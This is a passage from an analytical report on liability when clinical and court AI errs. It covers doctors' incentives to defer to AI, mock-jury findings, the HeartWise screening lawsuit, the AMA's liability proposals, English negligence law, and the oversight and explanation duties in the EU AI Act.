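Suppose full liability is 100. If agreeing with a wrong AI costs her half of that, X is −50 and the threshold is −50 / −150, or one third. If it costs her only 20, the threshold is −20 / −120, or one sixth. The more the AI's agreement protects her, the less likely the AI has to be right for her to follow it.

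If both kinds of error would harm the patient equally, the patient does best when the doctor agrees with the AI only if it is more likely right than wrong, so the patient's threshold is one half. Between the two thresholds, agreeing protects the doctor but makes a wrong diagnosis more likely. If the AI has a 40% chance of being right for each of 100 patients and X is −50, agreeing every time produces 60 wrong diagnoses and a total penalty of 60 × 50 = 3,000 for the doctor. Disagreeing every time produces 40 wrong diagnoses but a total penalty of 40 × 100 = 4,000. The doctor therefore faces a smaller penalty for agreeing, even though it leads to 20 more wrong diagnoses. This is defensive practice, and the consequences of error for the Kentucky judges have the same structure.

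Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with an accuracy below 50% would be unlikely to win certification. The conflict can still arise with a more accurate AI, because a particular output may be much less likely to be right than the system's overall accuracy suggests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of them along with 49 of the 980 healthy scans. It is right about 95% of the time overall, but only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, are correct. If X is −20, a doctor who knows nothing else about a flagged scan would protect herself by agreeing with the AI, even though the flag is probably false.

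The patient's threshold also changes when one error is worse than the other. If missing a bleed does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the patient is better off if the doctor acts on any flag with more than a 10% chance of being right. A doctor with a threshold of one sixth, or about 17%, would dismiss some flags she should act on. The incentive to agree with the AI harms patients only when it pushes the doctor's threshold below the patient's.

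Some researchers expect that point to be reached less and less often. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, it also outperforms doctors and AI working together. In such fields, a doctor who agreed with the AI out of fear would often be helping the patient.

### The model against the mock juries

The *NEJM AI* experiment gives a rough measure of how much agreeing with the AI protects the doctor. Suppose the doctor's expected liability is proportional to the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff. In the bleed case, that share is 50.0% for agreeing with a wrong AI and 72.9% for disagreeing with a correct one, so the doctor's threshold is 50.0 / (50.0 + 72.9), or about 41%. In the cancer case it is about 45%. Both are much closer to the patient's threshold of one half than to one third or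 one sixth, so on these figures the range where the doctor's and patient's interests conflict is fairly narrow.

Agreeing with the AI was a weak defence. A radiologist who missed the bleed when the AI also missed it did only 6 points better than one who missed it without AI, while one who missed a bleed the AI had flagged did 17 points worse. The penalty for disagreeing accounts for nearly three-quarters of the difference between agreeing and disagreeing in the bleed case, and about nine-tenths in the cancer case. The AI's main effect on these mock jurors was to make them blame the radiologist more when she contradicted it, whereas Wei and colleagues emphasise that an opaque AI can take some of the blame off a doctor.

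When jurors are told that the AI's false omission rate is 1%, agreeing with it becomes a real defence. Agreement gives the doctor a 22-point advantage in the bleed case compared with no AI, and the threshold falls to about 32%. A defence lawyer who tells the jury how rarely the AI's clear results are wrong will help the client, but if doctors come to expect this, they will have more reason to accept a clear result that they doubt.

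The model also has an internal tension. Wei and colleagues argue that agreeing with the AI lets a doctor shift liability to the manufacturer, but also that patients will often sue the doctor because a defect in complex software is so hard to prove. If the manufacturer is not held liable, X is close to −L and agreeing protects the doctor very little. Lawton and colleagues describe this situation when they warn that clinicians may become liability sinks, and a value near −L fits the mock verdicts better than the smaller values of X do.

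However, the check is flawed because all the radiologists in the experiment were on trial for missing a disease. Nobody judged one who had sent a healthy patient for more tests, which is what agreeing with a false flag would usually lead to.

### The extra scan

A radiologist who doubts an AI flag can usually recommend another scan instead of accepting or dismissing the flag. If the second scan is clear, the patient has lost some time and money and may have been anxious while waiting, but is unlikely to sue.

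Adding the option of an extra scan to the model changes the result considerably. Suppose a wrong diagnosis would harm the patient by 100, and the scan harms the patient by 5 but always settles the matter. The patient benefits from the scan only if the radiologist has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If she is 98% sure that a flag is false, dismissing it carries an expected harm of 2 and scanning carries a harm of 5, so the patient is better off without the scan. But dismissing the flag exposes the radiologist to a small risk of a lawsuit and scanning to almost none, so she has a reason to order the scan however confident she is.

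Every false flag creates another decision of this kind. In the hypothetical hospital above, the AI wrongly flagged 49 healthy people for every 18 bleeds it found. Bernstein told Axios that he worries about more follow-up scans and exams, which raise costs and make patients anxious. His co-author Grayson Baird, quoted by Penn State, raised the same concern about radiologists who find it too risky to disagree with AI. An extra scan isn't always available. Stroke patients need t-PA within hours, so a radiologist who delays the decision may harm a patient who has no bleed.

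Doctors practised defensive medicine long before AI. In a literature review, Wei and colleagues give the examples of ordering needless tests and refusing to treat high-risk patients. They report that researchers have found the practice in the United States, Britain, Japan and continental Europe, and that it varies by specialty. The studies they cite include surveys in which doctors describe their own behaviour. Ordering another test because a case is truly uncertain is not defensive, but a doctor may not know whether she ordered a scan out of fear or caution.

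Radiologists have particular reason to fear lawsuits. In a survey of breast-imaging specialists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% named this fear as a source of stress. Diagnostic Imaging's *Hidden burdens of contemporary radiology practice* lists excessive follow-up imaging among the defensive strategies some radiologists adopt.

It is much less certain whether fear of liability already makes doctors agree with AI. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk when their assessment differed from an AI recommendation. One asked what would happen if a tool flagged a patient as suicidal and the psychiatrist, after talking to the patient, disagreed. But in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, only 3 of 20 clinicians raised the danger of not following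 an AI, and 2 thought AI tools could help them legally by documenting the reasons for a decision.

A wider review, *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, found that most physicians would rely on their own or a colleague's judgement if it conflicted with the AI's. It also found only three studies dealing with malpractice and four with liability. What doctors say they would do is weak evidence, since few would tell an interviewer that they would defer to a machine against their own judgement. Bernstein's observation that a wrong AI can lead radiologists astray comes closer to measuring behaviour, but the radiologists may simply have found the AI convincing. Comparing hospitals that keep AI flags on the permanent record with hospitals that delete them would better test whether fear of liability makes radiologists agree with the AI.

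### The expectation of perfect reliance

In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article, Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University, the surgeon Yemeng Lu-Myers, and Shefali Patil of the University of Texas describe the doctor's position as a "superhuman" dilemma. Hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors, but leave them responsible for knowing when to trust it and when to override it. A doctor can fail by following wrong advice or by ignoring right advice, and it is hard to tell which advice is right when the model is opaque. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) quotes a typical complaint from doctors about AI: "Sometimes it’s right and sometimes it’s wrong, and I don’t know when or why."

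An invented example shows how demanding this expectation is. Out of 100 scans, an AI reads 90 correctly and a radiologist 85, and both are wrong on 3. They disagree on 19 scans, of which the AI is right on 12 and the radiologist on 7. She would get 90 right by always deferring to the AI, and 97 by always siding with whichever of them was correct. But to get 97 she would have to know the answer to all 19 disputed scans, in which case she wouldn't need the AI. After an injury, the jury sees one of those 19 scans, already knows who was right, and may ask why the radiologist didn't know too.

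In Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, Patil describes pressure from both sides. He says a doctor who ignores the AI and makes a mistake has to explain why she ignored it, while one who follows a bad recommendation is held responsible because the AI is not a person. The mock trials support the first claim more clearly than the second. Jurors blamed the radiologist heavily for contradicting a correct AI. They were not lenient when he made the same mistake as the AI, but they blamed him only about as much as if there had been no AI.

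The article cites research in which people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. The American Medical Association wants legislators to shift that burden, but Myers and his colleagues concentrate on what hospitals can do. They recommend checklists for evaluating AI advice, records of when it turned out to be right, and simulation training in which doctors can make mistakes safely. The records seem the most useful. If a radiologist knows that three-quarters of the flags on a certain kind of scan are false, she has a reason to dismiss one, and the figure could help her in court. But she can't tell from the records whether the particular flag she is looking at is correct.

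### Wei's "AI Colleague"

As a remedy, Wei and colleagues propose an "AI Colleague", which, unlike the Oracle, justifies its conclusions as fully as another doctor would. Since the doctor can then judge the reasoning, they no longer share out liability and instead hold her fully liable for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis as well as for rejecting a right one.

She can still agree every time, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)L. Or she can assess each output herself, in which case she pays for the AI errors she fails to catch and for the correct outputs she wrongly rejects. Wei and colleagues assume that both depend on her diligence *k* and the system's explainability *E*, each measured from 0 to 1. The share of the AI's errors that she catches is *kpE*, and the share of its correct outputs that she rejects is (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*). Setting the costs of the two strategies equal gives the diligence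 at which independent assessment starts to pay:

*k* = (1 − *pE*) / ((1 − *p*)*E* + 1 − *pE*).

If a system is right 70% of the time and perfectly explainable, a doctor needs diligence above 0.5 for reviewing its outputs to beat always agreeing with them. With L at 100, always agreeing has an expected cost of 30. If her diligence is 0.8, she catches 56% of the errors and wrongly rejects 6% of the correct outputs, which lowers her expected cost to 17.4. If explainability drops to one half, the diligence she needs rises to about 0.81, and the same doctor does slightly better by always agreeing. On these assumptions, doctors have more incentive to judge the AI's outputs for themselves when those outputs are well explained.

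The formulas are guesses about how doctors behave, and one is doubtful because it implies that a more accurate AI makes errors that are easier to catch. The few errors left in a very accurate system may well be the most convincing ones. The formulas also imply that a perfectly diligent doctor with perfect explanations would miss 30% of the errors of an AI that is right 70% of the time. The model assigns her full liability for those errors too, although Wei and colleagues say elsewhere that the standard of care should depend on whether she could have recognised the error.

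The change is not obviously attractive to doctors. Under the Oracle, with X at −50, a doctor who always agrees with a system that is right 70% of the time has an expected liability of 15. The diligent doctor with a perfectly explainable system has an expected liability of 17.4, even though she makes fewer mistakes. A doctor who cared only about her own liability would therefore choose the opaque system.

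Manufacturers have the opposite incentive. Wei and colleagues argue that once a product is accurate enough to be certified, its manufacturer gains more from making it explainable than from making it more accurate, because explanations transfer control, and with it responsibility, to the doctor. They would hold the manufacturer solely liable if an explanation misrepresents how the AI reached its conclusion and a diligent doctor could not have noticed. But somebody would first have to prove that the explanation was false. Until then, a manufacturer can reduce its liability by supplying explanations that look adequate, whether or not they help the doctor catch a mistake.

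## The HeartWise lawsuit and doctors' demand that vendors share liability

A software company can also limit its liability by contract, such as through a licence that leaves every medical decision to doctors. In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court considered such a licence in a suit over the death of a 29-year-old man whose heart screening had come back normal. The largest US doctors' organisation now wants laws that would shift liability from doctors to vendors. The Alabama case helps show what those laws would change.

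The software in the case compared test results with fixed protocols developed by a doctor at the University of Minnesota, rather than using a learned model. The case shows how a court divides responsibility between a vendor and a clinic, but it is a poor guide to proving what went wrong inside a neural network.

### A clean bill of health

Lowell Sampson died in December 2014, aged 56, of right ventricular dysplasia, a heart defect present from birth. His family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. His daughter, a nurse, recommended a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, that offered a screening programme called HeartWise. The state supreme court's opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, available in full on Justia, describes what happened there.

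Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic through a company called Isaac Health. They licensed the programme, a set of up to 31 tests, from HeartWise, a company based in Austin, Texas. Lowell's son Joshua took the tests on August 21, 2015. Several people then handled his results:

- The clinic's ultrasound technician measured his left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.
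- Saylor read his electrocardiogram (EKG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and judged it normal.
- The clinic sent the measurements to Austin, but Saylor did not believe it sent the ultrasound images.
- HeartWise staff typed the measurements into the company's software, which marked each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report.
- Saylor reviewed the report when it came back. It put the ultrasound measurements in the normal range.
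- On September 18 a nurse practitioner at the clinic went through the report with Joshua and his mother.

According to his mother, the nurse practitioner advised him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco, and told him in substance that he had "a clean bill of health". He asked whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, and the nurse practitioner said yes. Seventeen days later he collapsed at home and died. A private autopsy found that he had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, which had disturbed his heart's rhythm.

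Saylor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Joshua died. In the report, "normal" for the ultrasound meant only that the technician's measurements fell within the protocol's limits, and "normal" for the EKG was Saylor's own reading, returned to him in print. Joshua went home believing that a thorough examination had cleared his heart.

The ultrasound also covered only the left ventricle, and his father's disease was in the right one, so even a perfect reading would not have told the family what they had come to the clinic to find out. These problems did not depend on the software being secret or complex. A doctor who doubted the word "normal" could have looked at the images.

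### Which claims survived

Joshua's widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and both doctors in 2017. Alabama allows a single claim for wrongful death, and she based hers on two legal theories, negligence and fraud. The state allows only punitive damages for wrongful death, which punish the wrongdoer rather than compensate the family. In September 2022, four days before the trial was due to start, the judge granted summary judgment, a ruling that decides a case without a trial, to all the defendants. Alabama's supreme court reversed part of that decision in May 2023.

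| Defendant | Theory | Result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic and doctors | Negligence | Revived | They had never asked for summary judgment on it |
| HeartWise | Negligence | Failed | The alleged errors were in medical care, which was the clinic's job |
| HeartWise | Fraud | Revived | A jury could find that Joshua relied on the company's website |
| Clinic | Fraud | Failed | He saw its sign and brochures only after arriving for his appointment |

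The court revived the negligence theory against the doctors for a procedural reason and expressed no view on how well they had treated Joshua. Two of the nine justices would not have revived it, because Alicia's lawyers had not first pointed out the mistake to the trial judge.

Her own experts disagreed about the doctors' handling of the EKG. Jared Ellis, a family doctor, thought it could be read as normal. Joseph Salloum, a cardiologist, said its quality was so poor that he would have asked for another. His main criticism was that the clinic should never have put Joshua through the programme. The programme looked for conditions such as blocked neck arteries and aneurysms of the aorta, which almost nobody has at 29, and suited people in their fifties. It made no sense to him that Joshua and his mother had the same screening.

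To prove fraud, Alicia had to show that HeartWise made a false statement about an important fact, that Joshua reasonably relied on it, and that harm followed. According to her complaint, the company claimed that its programme could detect conditions with "hidden" symptoms and used algorithms that compared results with decades of data. HeartWise argued that any fraud claim ended when Joshua died, since he had not filed one. The court rejected this argument because the suit was over his death.

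In the trial court, the company had otherwise disputed only whether Joshua relied on its claims. His mother testified that the family had probably looked at the website together before making the appointments. She also said she did not know what he had read there, and that he would have gone on his sister's recommendation alone. Eight justices thought a jury could still conclude that the website helped persuade him. Justice Greg Cook dissented, noting that when the clinic's form asked how Joshua had heard of it, he answered "Sister" and left the internet box unmarked. The court did not decide whether the website's claims were false or had caused his death.

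### How far the licence protected HeartWise

The licence gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court used the licence to work out which tasks belonged to whom. That authority explains only part of why one theory of liability failed, and the court revived another theory, fraud. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because doctors kept the final say under the licence, but leaves out the fraud theory.

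On negligence, Alicia's lawyers argued that HeartWise could foresee that a mistake in a report might injure a patient. They compared HeartWise to a vending-machine distributor that the same court had held responsible after a machine in a hotel electrocuted a child. The court agreed that a material mistake could foreseeably cause injury. It also accepted that HeartWise would have been responsible for entering data wrongly or using inaccurate protocols, but Alicia had not alleged either mistake and had no evidence of one.

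Her lawyers argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme badly, but they had not put this in her complaint. Salloum had also testified that he was not criticising HeartWise. The errors she did allege, such as failing to diagnose the disease or refer Joshua to a cardiologist, were errors of medical care. Alabama's medical liability statute governs such errors, and both sides agreed that it did not cover HeartWise.

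A patient who could prove that the software's limits for "normal" were wrong might therefore have had a case against HeartWise, even though the clinic made the final decision. The company's lawyers compared the software to an X-ray machine, since a doctor orders the test, interprets the result and chooses the treatment. But an X-ray machine doesn't label a result "normal", and a vendor whose software does has done some of the interpreting.

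Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for the behavior of the AI systems they design, train and deploy. The Alabama ruling only partly supports this claim, because the court thought HeartWise was responsible for the accuracy of its protocols but not for the diagnosis.

A learned model would make it harder for a patient to use the opening that the court left. A cardiologist could compare each limit in HeartWise's protocols with accepted medical practice and say which were wrong, but a neural network has no such list of limits. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, quoted by the South African news site Medical Brief, says patients may struggle to get information about a product's inner workings, to propose a reasonable alternative design, or to prove that the AI caused the harm. He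 also expects defendants to blame one another, as HeartWise did when it argued that Alicia was trying to hold it to a duty that only the clinic and its doctors owed.

### Who pays after the verdict

Cohen adds that the parties may have already shifted liability between themselves by contract. They usually do this with an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. Such a clause can matter more to a doctor than a jury's verdict. The licence terms that the Alabama court quoted divide up tasks but don't include an indemnity.

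Suppose a jury awards $1 million and finds a vendor 70% responsible and a clinic 30%. Without an indemnity, the vendor pays $700,000 and the clinic $300,000. If the clinic has agreed to indemnify the vendor, it also covers the vendor's share and pays the full $1 million. The clinic's malpractice insurance may not cover the vendor's share, because these policies often exclude liability that a doctor has taken on by contract. A large hospital group might persuade a vendor to drop the clause, but a two-doctor practice usually has to accept the standard terms or do without the product.

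A law that makes vendors liable would achieve little if they could pass the cost back to customers through the licence. This is presumably why the American Medical Association's (AMA) campaign also covers indemnity clauses.

### What the AMA is asking for

The AMA has wanted limits on doctors' liability for some time. In a document on the White House's AI action plan, it supported limiting their liability for "AI errors and performance issues". An earlier AMA brief for campaigns in state legislatures made liability one of three priorities, covering both doctors who use AI and those who decline to. The AMA also opposed a federal proposal on discriminatory algorithms. According to its AI principles, the final rule requires doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce such discrimination, which is difficult for a doctor who cannot see how a model works.

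On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a fuller framework that builds on recent guidance about how organisations should use and govern clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives distinct responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the reasoning that doctors cannot be the only protection against harm from clinical AI when they have little control over how companies develop it and hospitals deploy it. The framework also targets vendors' indemnity clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

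In November the AMA followed this with a policy calling for state and federal legislation. Bettelheim describes its main demands:

- Doctors would not be liable when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- If a doctor has to use a particular product, the hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

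The AMA gives the example of a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may have no way to check what information the system used. The example is similar to the insulin case that Lawton and colleagues used to describe a liability sink. It is the AMA's best argument, because if the doctor cannot discover the error, holding her liable won't make her more careful and may only make her avoid the tool.

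The rule on compulsory use would matter even to doctors whose hospitals already pay their damages. In the United States, whoever pays a malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf must report it to a federal database, which hospitals check before letting a doctor practise there. If the patient had to claim against the hospital or the vendor instead of the doctor, the doctor would have no such entry on her record.

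It is less clear how much liability worries doctors in their daily work. The AMA, which lobbies for them, calls liability a top issue that makes them hesitate to adopt AI. The clinicians interviewed for the studies in the previous section were more divided about the legal risk.

### HeartWise under the AMA's rules

The AMA's scheme would probably have changed little for the Sampsons. The table compares the scheme with current law for the two main accusations in the case and for two hypothetical variations.

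| What went wrong | Who could pay now | Who could pay under the AMA's scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clinic chose unsuitable tests and nobody read the images | Clinic and doctors | Clinic and doctors |
| HeartWise's website misled Joshua | HeartWise | HeartWise |
| Invented: the software's limits for "normal" were wrong | HeartWise, and the doctors if they were careless in trusting it | HeartWise |
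| Invented: a hospital made its doctors use faulty software | Hospital, vendor and any careless doctor | Hospital and vendor |

The first row depends on what "as intended" means. Salloum thought the programme suited people in their fifties, and by that standard the clinic misused it on a man of 29. But HeartWise advertised "comprehensive screening" in its brochure, and the opinion mentions no age limit. If the vendor's marketing defines the intended use, Nixon and Saylor could argue that they used the programme as intended. Customers would then have more protection from patients' claims when a vendor advertised its product more broadly.

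Even that argument might not have helped the doctors. The AMA wants to protect doctors from liability for injuries caused by an AI product, and no expert testified that HeartWise's software had made a mistake. Saylor read the EKG himself, and the clinic failed to have the ultrasound images read. The rule on compulsory use would not have helped the doctors either, because they owned the clinic and had chosen the programme. The AMA's scheme assigns separate duties to doctors and to the organisations that deploy AI, but in a small practice these are often the same people.

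The duty to disclose limitations might have done the most good, because it could have prevented the death. Ellis testified that the family might have thought the tests completely ruled out what they were worried about. The duty could have required HeartWise to state on every report that the ultrasound examined one chamber of the heart and could not rule out inherited disease. That would have given Joshua a reason to ask for a full examination and the nurse practitioner a reason to suggest one. A disclosure only to the clinic when it signed the licence would have helped him much less.

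Compulsory insurance would help a patient collect from a small vendor that could not otherwise pay. It might not have helped Alicia Sampson, because insurers commonly refuse to cover deliberate fraud, and fraud was the only theory left against HeartWise.

### What a shield could do to patients and to care

The AMA's scheme, in the third row of the table, removes one defendant without making the other easier to sue. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of proving that the doctor was careless and, independently, a 20% chance of proving that the software was faulty. At present she has a 60% chance of winning against at least one of them. If the law shields the doctor, her chance falls to 20%. Insurance for the vendor doesn't change this figure, because an insurer pays only after the patient has proved her case or persuaded the vendor to settle. It would be fairer to combine the doctor's shield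 with a lighter burden of proof for the patient, which the European Union's new product liability directive provides in certain cases.

A shield could also make doctors less careful. In Wei and colleagues' model, the AMA's shield would cut the penalty for agreeing with a wrong AI to zero. It probably wouldn't change the penalty for rejecting a correct one, since a patient harmed that way was not injured by the AI. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure that an output is wrong, and full liability is 100. Her expected liability is 5 if she rejects the output and zero if she agrees with it, so if she thought only about lawsuits, she would agree every time.

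Few doctors think only about lawsuits, and a doctor protected from them could still lose her licence for bad care. But checking can lapse easily, as it did in the HeartWise case, where nobody at the clinic read the ultrasound images even though the doctors had no such protection.

Lawmakers could reduce the danger by protecting only doctors who had examined the patient's results for themselves. "Use as intended" might even be read to require this, if the product's instructions told doctors to check every output. But vendors write the instructions, so a vendor that wanted to avoid liability could tell doctors to verify everything, including things nobody could verify. After an injury, it could then argue that the doctor had not used the product as intended, which would shift liability to the doctor as the indemnity clause did before. To prevent this, a law would have to disregard instructions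 that a competent doctor could not realistically follow.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, because it is hard to find flaws in a "black box". AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both groups were commenting on federal regulation, not on the AMA's plan, but the plan depends on the outcome. If nobody monitors a model after hospitals start using it, its vendor will have little performance data to disclose, and a patient will have little evidence to prove a fault. The FDA also oversees only software that counts as a medical device, which leaves out some health care AI.

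### Adding defendants under English law

English negligence law offers a way to hold vendors liable without releasing doctors. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a Scottish case that English courts follow, the House of Lords held that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to a consumer it has no contract with. The claim concerned a bottle of ginger beer said to contain a snail, and the duty applied because the maker meant the bottle to reach the drinker with no reasonable possibility of anyone inspecting the contents on the way.

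A patient could make the same argument against a company that designs a diagnostic model. Because the claim is for negligence, it would not matter whether software counts as a product under the product liability statute. The company would answer that a doctor inspects each output before it affects the patient. That would be a good answer on the HeartWise facts, because the clinic had the ultrasound images, but it is weaker for an opaque model whose output the doctor has no practical way to check. The patient's argument that the designer owed her a duty of care therefore gets stronger as the model gets harder to check.

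The same reasoning could apply to people who approve systems for use. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), a passenger was hurt when a light aircraft built from a kit crashed. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector who had certified it as fit to fly owed the passenger a duty of care. A safety officer who approves a diagnostic model for a hospital could similarly owe a duty to the hospital's patients, and the hospital would normally pay damages if the officer was careless. English courts are more reluctant to impose such duties on public regulators.

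The patient would still have to prove carelessness, but she could do so without explaining why a neural network produced a particular output. She could ask which patients the developer had tested the model on, what error rate it had accepted, and whether the hospital had checked the model on patients like her. In the HeartWise case, the equivalent questions would be why the company chose an ultrasound of a single chamber, and whether it had told clinics that the programme was unsuitable for a 29-year-old worried about an inherited disease.

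## European Union law on oversight, explanation and defective software

A patient who sues a developer for negligence in England has to find out for herself how the company tested its model. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act of 2024, which covers the design and use of AI systems, will soon make companies record much of this before they sell high-risk AI. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 sets out when a manufacturer must compensate someone injured by a defective product. Its rules start on 9 December 2026 and will let courts order a manufacturer to hand over evidence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the decisions that computers may make about people from their personal data.

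Two invented cases show how these laws work together. In the first, an AI system marks a woman's scan as clear and the radiologist agrees. Nine months later, another doctor finds the tumour they missed, which has since spread. In the second, a judge reads that a risk tool has rated a man as likely to reoffend, and sends him to prison for two years.

### How court tools and medical devices become high-risk

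Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Court tools fall into this category because of their use for sensitive tasks listed in Annex III, such as assessing whether someone will reoffend and helping judges to interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case.

The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives examples from draft guidelines, including tools that criminal courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The maker of an Annex III system can avoid the high-risk label if the system has little influence on decisions, but not if it profiles people, as these tools do. The Commission's reading is open to challenge because the entry on reoffending refers to tools used by or for law enforcement authorities, and a sentencing judge is not obviously one. A risk score might still fall under the entry on judges, as help in interpreting the facts.

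The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes software that drafts the reasoning of a judgment as high-risk, but not software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases by workload. Judge Neals's intern used a general chatbot that its maker had not designed for courts. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that uses such a system for a high-risk purpose takes on the maker's duties. An EU court that adopted ChatGPT to draft its rulings might therefore have to test and document it as if the court had built it.

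Medical devices become high-risk through existing product safety law, under a two-part test reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of one, under an EU safety law listed in Annex I, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. EU medical device rules require this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the tumour detector qualifies as high-risk.

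The AI Act might not cover some of the tools in earlier cases. It applies only to systems that infer how to produce an output, not to software that just carries out rules written by people. HeartWise's fixed protocols would probably fall outside it. COMPAS is a harder case because it seems to be a points formula derived from statistics. If the Act did not cover such a formula, a vendor could keep it secret without breaking the Act.

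### What makers, hospitals and courts must do

The Act calls the maker a provider and the organisation using the system a deployer. In the two invented cases the deployers are the hospital and the court, not the radiologist and the judge.

*Article 13* of the Act (European Commission online edition) requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, the circumstances likely to reduce it and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. That would help the clinician described by Lawton and colleagues, who did not know that her model was less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. But the instructions have to cover the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so a company can sell a neural network that gives no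 reasons as long as doctors can interpret its results properly. The courts have not yet decided whether doctors can properly interpret a result of "clear" with no explanation.

*Article 14*, in the same European Commission edition, requires the maker to supply the system in a form that lets human overseers understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

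The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital or court must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the maker's instructions and monitor the system. If the system appears dangerous, it must suspend its use and alert the maker and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months.

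The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the time a patient has to sue. Wei and colleagues put the limit for negligence claims in Italy at five years. In Germany it is generally three years from when the patient learns of the injury and who caused it. In the invented case, nine months passed before anyone found the tumour. A hospital that kept its logs for only six months would already have deleted the record of what the AI reported, unless national rules on medical records required it to keep them longer.

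Under the Act, regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties. The fines go to the state, so they do not compensate the patient.

### Who has a right to an explanation

A prisoner may have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The article applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

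The Article requires the court to explain its own decision and what part the tool played in it, but does not expressly require it to explain why the tool produced that score. A judge could perhaps comply by writing that the score was high and that she weighed it alongside the man's record and the seriousness of the offence. Eric Loomis received about that much explanation in Wisconsin, and he complained that he could not see how COMPAS had calculated his score.

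The woman with the tumour has no such right, because Article 86 covers only Annex III systems and her hospital's detector is high-risk under Annex I, as is most AI that interprets scans or recommends treatment. The AI Act also does not require the hospital to tell her that it used AI, because that duty, in Article 26, is limited to Annex III systems too.

Annex III includes some health software, such as systems that prioritise emergency patients or help public authorities decide who is eligible for health services. The European Commission gives the example of a system that checks eligibility for preventive screening, such as mammograms. A woman could therefore demand an explanation if that system turned her down for a mammogram, but not if an AI misread the scan. The legislators may have assumed that device law already protected patients. That law requires evidence that a device is safe and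 works, but the evidence doesn't explain what happened in an individual patient's case.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the dates are now:

| Rules | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
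| High-risk duties for Annex III systems, such as court tools | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Article 86 still applies from its original date, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply to court tools until December 2027. A court that received a request today could argue that no tool is legally high-risk yet. The man's lawyer could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Some organisations are preparing for requests anyway. Austria's social affairs ministry, for example, commissioned *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual on the subject from the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center.

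Systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The exemption covers every copy of a design, so a company that sells one copy of a tumour detector before August 2028 can keep selling the same design afterwards. A private hospital could buy one in 2029 that never had to satisfy Articles 13 and 14. Companies that regularly retrain their models will lose the exemption sooner, which gives them a reason not to update old models.

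Device makers may get further relief. By August 2027 the European Commission has to specify which AI Act duties it can reduce because device law already gives equal protection. Its *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2025) would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's Annex I, as the 2026 amendments did with machinery. Articles 13, 14 and 26 would then no longer apply to them directly.

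### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious, with exceptions such as decisions authorised by law. A person who faces such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15. For years it seemed that an organisation could avoid both provisions by having an employee approve the computer's result.

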